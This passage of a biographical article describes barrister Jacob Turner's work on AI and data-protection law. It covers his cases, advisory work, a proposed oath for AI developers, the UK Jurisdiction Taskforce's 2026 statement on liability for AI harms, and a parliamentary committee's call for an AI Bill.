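Turner's part in this is unclear. His speaker biography at Legal Futures credits him with "representing the claimants", and the text he supplied to the directory calls the drivers his clients. His current chambers profile does not mention the case. A Dutch lawyer, Anton Ekker, represented the drivers in Amsterdam, and English barristers do not normally argue cases in Dutch courts, so Turner probably advised the drivers or their Dutch lawyers. The profile does include another gig-economy dispute, in which a large platform threatened to sue his client, a technology company, for misusing the platform's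 confidential information.

### Ashley and the right to see one's data

Data protection law also gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Mike Ashley, the founder of Sports Direct, used this right against HMRC, the UK tax authority. HMRC had investigated his tax affairs and his sale of properties to Sports Direct, and then abandoned the investigation.

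The right covers only information that relates to the person asking. HMRC's valuation of a shop, for instance, is about a building, but it was also about Ashley if HMRC used it to work out how much tax he owed. In January 2025 the High Court held that HMRC had read the right too narrowly, but did not accept that everything in a tax investigation is the taxpayer's personal data.

Turner's profile calls the 2025 judgment one of the leading cases on the scope of such requests. It links his role, under Richard Lissack KC, to a further judgment in 2026, but does not make clear whether he acted at the earlier stage. He is also on Roman Abramovich's team in a similar dispute in Jersey, where the authorities are investigating Abramovich over alleged money laundering and breaches of sanctions. In both cases the client is using a privacy right to find out what investigators know about him, which can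 help in other disputes with them.

### Explainability statements and compliance

Turner also advises clients who are not in a dispute. They have included a large car manufacturer that wanted a global AI ethics policy, an asset manager, a venture capital firm and a person who planned to use a trading algorithm.

His chambers also credit him with drafting the first AI explainability statement approved by the ICO. Such a statement is a public document explaining how an organisation designs and uses an AI system. One reason to write one is that data protection law requires an organisation that makes important decisions about people entirely by computer to give those people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Guidance that the ICO published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020 suggests telling people why a system reached its decision, what data it used and whom they can ask for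 a review. It also suggests explaining how the organisation checked that the system was fair, safe and accurate, and what effects the system might have on people.

A company that sorts job applications with AI, for example, could use a statement to tell applicants which of their answers the system scores, how the company tests for bias and when a recruiter looks at the result. This would help an applicant decide whether to object. It would not explain a rejected applicant's low score, because the statement describes the system in general. The company writes the statement, so its value depends on whether anyone checks it. The profile does not name the organisation Turner worked for. The word "approved" may be too strong, because the law has no formal approval procedure for such statements and the ICO may only have reviewed the text.

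Turner later made this kind of advice at least part of a regular service. He worked with Minesh Tanna and colleagues at the law firm Simmons & Simmons and the consultancy Best Practice AI to launch a compliance framework for businesses that use AI. According to an undated notice from Fountain Court Chambers, the framework is meant to help clients in different industries follow data protection law, new AI regulations and good ethical practice.

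## Public advice, teaching and later proposals on AI law

Turner has advised governments and international organisations on AI, as well as private clients. A 2024 version of his profile at Fountain Court Chambers describes him as advising the Office for AI, then the British government's AI policy unit. He advised the international police organisation INTERPOL and the United Nations crime and justice research institute, UNICRI, on ethical guidance for AI in policing and justice systems. He also advised a Middle Eastern country on drafting AI regulations and trained judges in two countries on the legal problems that AI creates.

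Governments rarely publish legal advice, and the evidence for this work is his chambers' profile. It does not name the Middle Eastern country, so readers cannot compare his advice with any rules that followed. In 2023, INTERPOL and UNICRI published a toolkit on responsible AI for police forces that fits the description of his work, but the profile does not mention it. Citations of his writing are easier to check. The profile lists one in the Law Society's 2019 study of algorithms in the justice system and another in a 2020 government report on AI and the duties of public servants.

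The Attorney General keeps panels of barristers in private practice whom government departments can instruct. Turner was on one by 2024, according to the profile. He was appointed again in September 2025 and January 2026, one of those times to the international law panel. Membership shows that the government trusts a barrister with its cases, but it does not make him an adviser on AI policy.

### Teaching and a textbook

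Turner began teaching at Cambridge in 2018 and at Singapore Management University in 2019, where he gives a course on AI regulation twice a year. He has also lectured at Oxford, New York University and the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg. According to Fountain Court Chambers, he gave seminars to the Chinese government and military at the invitation of the United Nations. In 2017, he had expected three powers, including China, to reject a ban on autonomous weapons.

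Turner wrote the chapter on international regulation in *The Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a textbook for practising lawyers edited by Matt Hervey and Matthew Lavy. He had already covered the subject in *Robot Rules*. Lavy later worked with him on a statement of English law about harm caused by AI.

### Decisions AI should never take

Turner returned to the argument of his book in about 2020, in *Are there any decisions which AI should never take?*, an article for the magazine of the Legal 500, a directory of lawyers. The article starts from the difference between AI and ordinary software. Turner illustrates it with *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades that a computer program had made at about 250 times the market price. The trial judge called the programs deterministic, meaning that they did only what their programmers had told them to do, and compared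 them to a kitchen blender. The court could therefore ask what the programmer had known when he wrote the code. The Court of Appeal agreed in February 2020, although Lord Mance, Turner's former judge, dissented.

This question is much less useful when a system learns. Turner's example is AlphaGo, which played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves looked like a mistake even to its own programmers, but several hours later it turned out to have won the game. If a system causes harm through a choice like that, a court will learn little from what the programmer intended.

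Turner concluded that existing laws were "not well designed" for decisions by AI, because they generally govern choices made by people. He also asked what standard a court should apply. Negligence law compares a defendant with a reasonable person rather than a perfect one, as a concession to human limitations. It is unclear whether an AI system should get the same concession if it is more accurate than any human but still makes errors.

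He discusses AI failures and what companies can do about them, but he never answers the question in his title or names a decision that he would forbid AI to take. One of his examples is Apple's credit card, which customers had accused of offering men far higher limits than women. New York's financial regulator later investigated and found no unlawful discrimination.

Turner was more definite in his practical advice. He wrote that the lists of ethical principles companies published between 2017 and mid-2019 had achieved very little, and that detailed checklists were replacing them. He saw a trend towards matching precautions to the risk of each use, and he expected binding laws in the United States, the European Union and China. The EU's AI Act of 2024 went further than his article by banning some uses of AI.

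### An oath for AI developers

In *Robot Rules*, Turner considered professional licences and an equivalent of the Hippocratic oath for people who build AI. He developed the idea with Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist and former solicitor, in "To control AI, we should regulate humans", which the Law Society Gazette published on 7 December 2023. They argued that the debate had focused on countries and companies and neglected the individuals who design the systems.

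Their case rests on a comparison with other professions. The law often regulates people whose work requires expertise that outsiders cannot judge and is dangerous if done badly. A patient, for example, cannot assess a surgeon's technique and has to rely on the surgeon's licence. Fountain Court Chambers' summary of the article also gives the example of airline pilots. Turner and Goodman thought AI development had the same features, since a patient is no better able to judge the design of a system that diagnoses cancer.

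Developers would take an oath modelled on the doctor's promise to do no harm. The oath alone would achieve little, so the proposal adds mandatory training and penalties for those who break the rules. It again follows medicine, where the regulator can stop doctors from practising.

The authors also wanted to strengthen developers against their employers. They pointed out that the law encourages even the most junior lawyer to question a superior when something seems wrong. Madai and co-authors, who had earlier made a similar case for professionalising AI development, described being approached at conferences by developers who thought their own work was unethical. Many asked whether they should risk their jobs over it. An oath would help such a developer only if the employer could not hire someone who hadn't taken it, so it would have to be compulsory.

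It also needs a definition of who must join, because AI developers have no common qualification or job title. Turner and Goodman borrowed a solution from financial services, where regulation depends on what people do. They define an "AI professional" as "an individual who develops AI systems in the course of business", and explain that this means being paid for the work. The definition would cover a salaried developer at a charity but not an unpaid volunteer, although volunteers write a good deal of the open-source software that others build on.

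In the Law Society Gazette, they respond to the objection that regulation would slow economic growth. They argue that developers would gain status and ethical guidance, that their employers could offer customers more assurance, and that Britain could then compete on quality. They cite the international reputation of British lawyers and accountants, which they attribute partly to strict regulation. This is plausible, but they don't estimate the costs.

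Protectionism may be a harder problem. A profession that controls its own entry requirements can use them to keep out competitors and raise its fees. Sharma (2025), who also proposes a Hippocratic oath for AI engineers, devotes a section of her article to countering this risk. The status that Turner and Goodman promise to licensed developers would give those developers a reason to keep others out. An independent regulator would reduce the danger. Turner and Goodman cite the Solicitors Regulation Authority as a regulator that few lawyers would abolish, but they do not discuss who would run the one for AI.

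They presented the scheme as one part of a wider system that would also regulate companies and the technology. Turner's later articles have been about lawyers and litigation. In another Law Society Gazette article, he suggested that AI, now a frequent cause of mass data misuse, could also help people bring mass claims over that misuse. In 2026 he wrote for Counsel, the magazine of the Bar, which summarised his view: the legal profession can still control regulation, but not the technology.

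### The legal statement on AI harms

Turner's best documented public work is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026. The UKJT, a government-backed body chaired by the Master of the Rolls, Sir Geoffrey Vos, publishes non-binding statements of how English law applies to new technology. According to Fountain Court Chambers, English courts have cited and followed its earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency.

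LawtechUK names six barristers as drafters: Matthew Lavy KC, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Turner. It credits them jointly, so no passage can safely be attributed to Turner alone. The drafters consulted a group of experts that included Ryan Abbott, Turner's colleague in the *Thaler* litigation. The UKJT also asked the public for comments on a draft until 13 February 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*. In April 2026, Turner discussed the draft on the podcast Law Pod UK with Michael Workman, a former Law Commission lawyer who was also in the expert group, according to Simon's *AI and its impact on private law, liability, causation, proximity* (2026).

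The statement covers only unintended harm under private law, which governs disputes between people or businesses. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker lists what the drafters left out, including intellectual property, competition claims, data protection and the use of AI by public authorities. Most of Turner's known AI cases fall within these exclusions, including the patent appeals, the banks' defence and the claims by Uber drivers.

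The drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous". Turner took a similar approach in *Robot Rules*, where he defined AI by its ability to make decisions. The drafters start from the position that AI has no legal personality in English law, so an AI system cannot owe anyone a duty or pay compensation. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system either, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by another person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

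Some organisations also have duties they cannot pass on to others, such as a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the UKJT's example of a National Health Service trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. It would then have to try to recover some of the money from the developer.

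If the parties have a contract, it will usually decide who pays. Otherwise, the main claim is in negligence, and the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused a foreseeable loss. The UKJT saw "no conceptual reason" why these rules could not apply to AI, but the result depends heavily on the defendant's place in the supply chain.

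A radiologist who uses AI to read scans owes the patient the same duty as one who reads them unaided. The tool's developer may also owe a duty if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The company that made the underlying general-purpose model is less likely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. Professionals can also be negligent for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have. A radiologist might therefore be liable for missing a cancer that an available system would have found.

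Causation is harder. A court normally asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's mistake, which can be difficult to answer if nobody knows why the system produced its output. The UKJT suggested that experts could rerun a system with different inputs or safeguards and compare the results. If the defendant failed to keep proper records, a court could draw conclusions in the claimant's favour.

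The final version also gives more weight to "material contribution", according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Suppose a developer skips a safety test, a hospital ignores a warning, and the two failures together injure a patient. If neither failure alone was necessary or sufficient, both defendants could escape liability under the ordinary test. A court may instead ask whether each failure materially contributed to the damage. English courts already do this in some industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the UKJT saw no reason in principle why they could not do so for AI.

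Liability without fault remains rare. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the UKJT thought that it generally covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, such as a robot. A person harmed by defective software alone therefore usually could not rely on the Act. The Law Commission is reviewing this.

### A chatbot's mistake

Suppose a solar panel manufacturer has a chatbot on its website. A homeowner asks whether a certain panel qualifies for a £3,000 government grant, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that it does. She buys the panels from an independent installer, so she has no contract with the manufacturer, and the government refuses her the grant.

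She cannot sue the chatbot, and the manufacturer is not vicariously liable for it. Her best claim is that the manufacturer itself made a negligent misstatement. Slaughter and May explain that a business may represent that its website's facilities, including chatbots, have its authority. A court would then probably treat the chatbot's answer as the company's own statement.

The homeowner must still show that the manufacturer owed her a duty and was careless. The UKJT suggested that a court should focus on the human decisions that allowed the false answer, such as those about design, testing and deployment. She has a good argument if the manufacturer never tested the chatbot on questions about grants, but if it tested the chatbot thoroughly and the error was a freak, she may lose even though her loss is the same.

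A clear notice that the answers are AI-generated and that nobody reviews them would help the manufacturer. But A&O Shearman note that a business giving such a notice may still imply something about how well it tested the tool. The developer of the underlying model probably made no statement to the homeowner.

In a real case with a similar result, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. Critics of legal personality for AI fear that companies would use it to avoid liability in this way.

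### Comparison with *Robot Rules*

In 2020 Turner called existing law "not well designed" for AI. In 2026 he helped to write a statement which concluded that English law can largely deal with the harm AI causes without a special liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026).

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The UKJT set out to describe the law as it is, and Whittaker, who was in the expert group, stresses that the statement contains no proposals for reform. *Robot Rules* was mostly about the law that societies ought to have. The statement also has five other authors, so it is weak evidence that Turner has changed his mind. The statement does not bind any court, although Mills & Reeve expect it to influence judges. They also quote the UKJT's warning that it is not legal advice.

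Even clear law can also leave a victim with nothing, because a loss usually stays with the person who suffered it if nobody was at fault. Slaughter and May report the UKJT's view that a developer or deployer could be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Turner had described this exception as a gap in his book and treated it as a reason for new rules, but the UKJT applies it as an ordinary limit of negligence law.

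The problem grows as AI systems become more independent. Pinsent Masons read the statement as meaning that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does. A&O Shearman note the UKJT's acknowledgement that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both can be true because, if no user is making the decisions, the developer is the obvious person to sue, but the claimant must still prove that the developer was careless and could have foreseen the harm. On highly autonomous systems, the statement therefore comes close to the book's argument.

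### The Joint Committee's call for legislation

Two months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights was much less confident about the law. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and demanded a dedicated AI Bill. The Committee, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions.

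The Committee and the UKJT differed partly because they addressed different subjects. The Committee was concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions about them, often made by public authorities. The UKJT had excluded much of this.

But they also disagree about contracts. The UKJT expected contracts to settle most questions of liability between businesses and saw no special difficulty with this. The Committee thought that large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and that those businesses were often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. A hospital or a small employer can seldom renegotiate a major AI company's terms, so the Committee's objection is strong even if English courts can enforce such contracts.

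The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes a Bill that would require every business in the supply chain to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. It would ban some uses of AI and require prior approval for others that carry a high risk. A single regulator would oversee the system and could punish companies that broke the rules.

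These proposals are closer to *Robot Rules* than to the statement Turner helped to draft. In the book, he had preferred legislation over case law, and general principles over separate rules for each industry.

The government had two months to respond. Privacy International, which gave evidence to the inquiry and campaigns for regulation, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments. On 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed liability and redress among the gaps in AI regulation.
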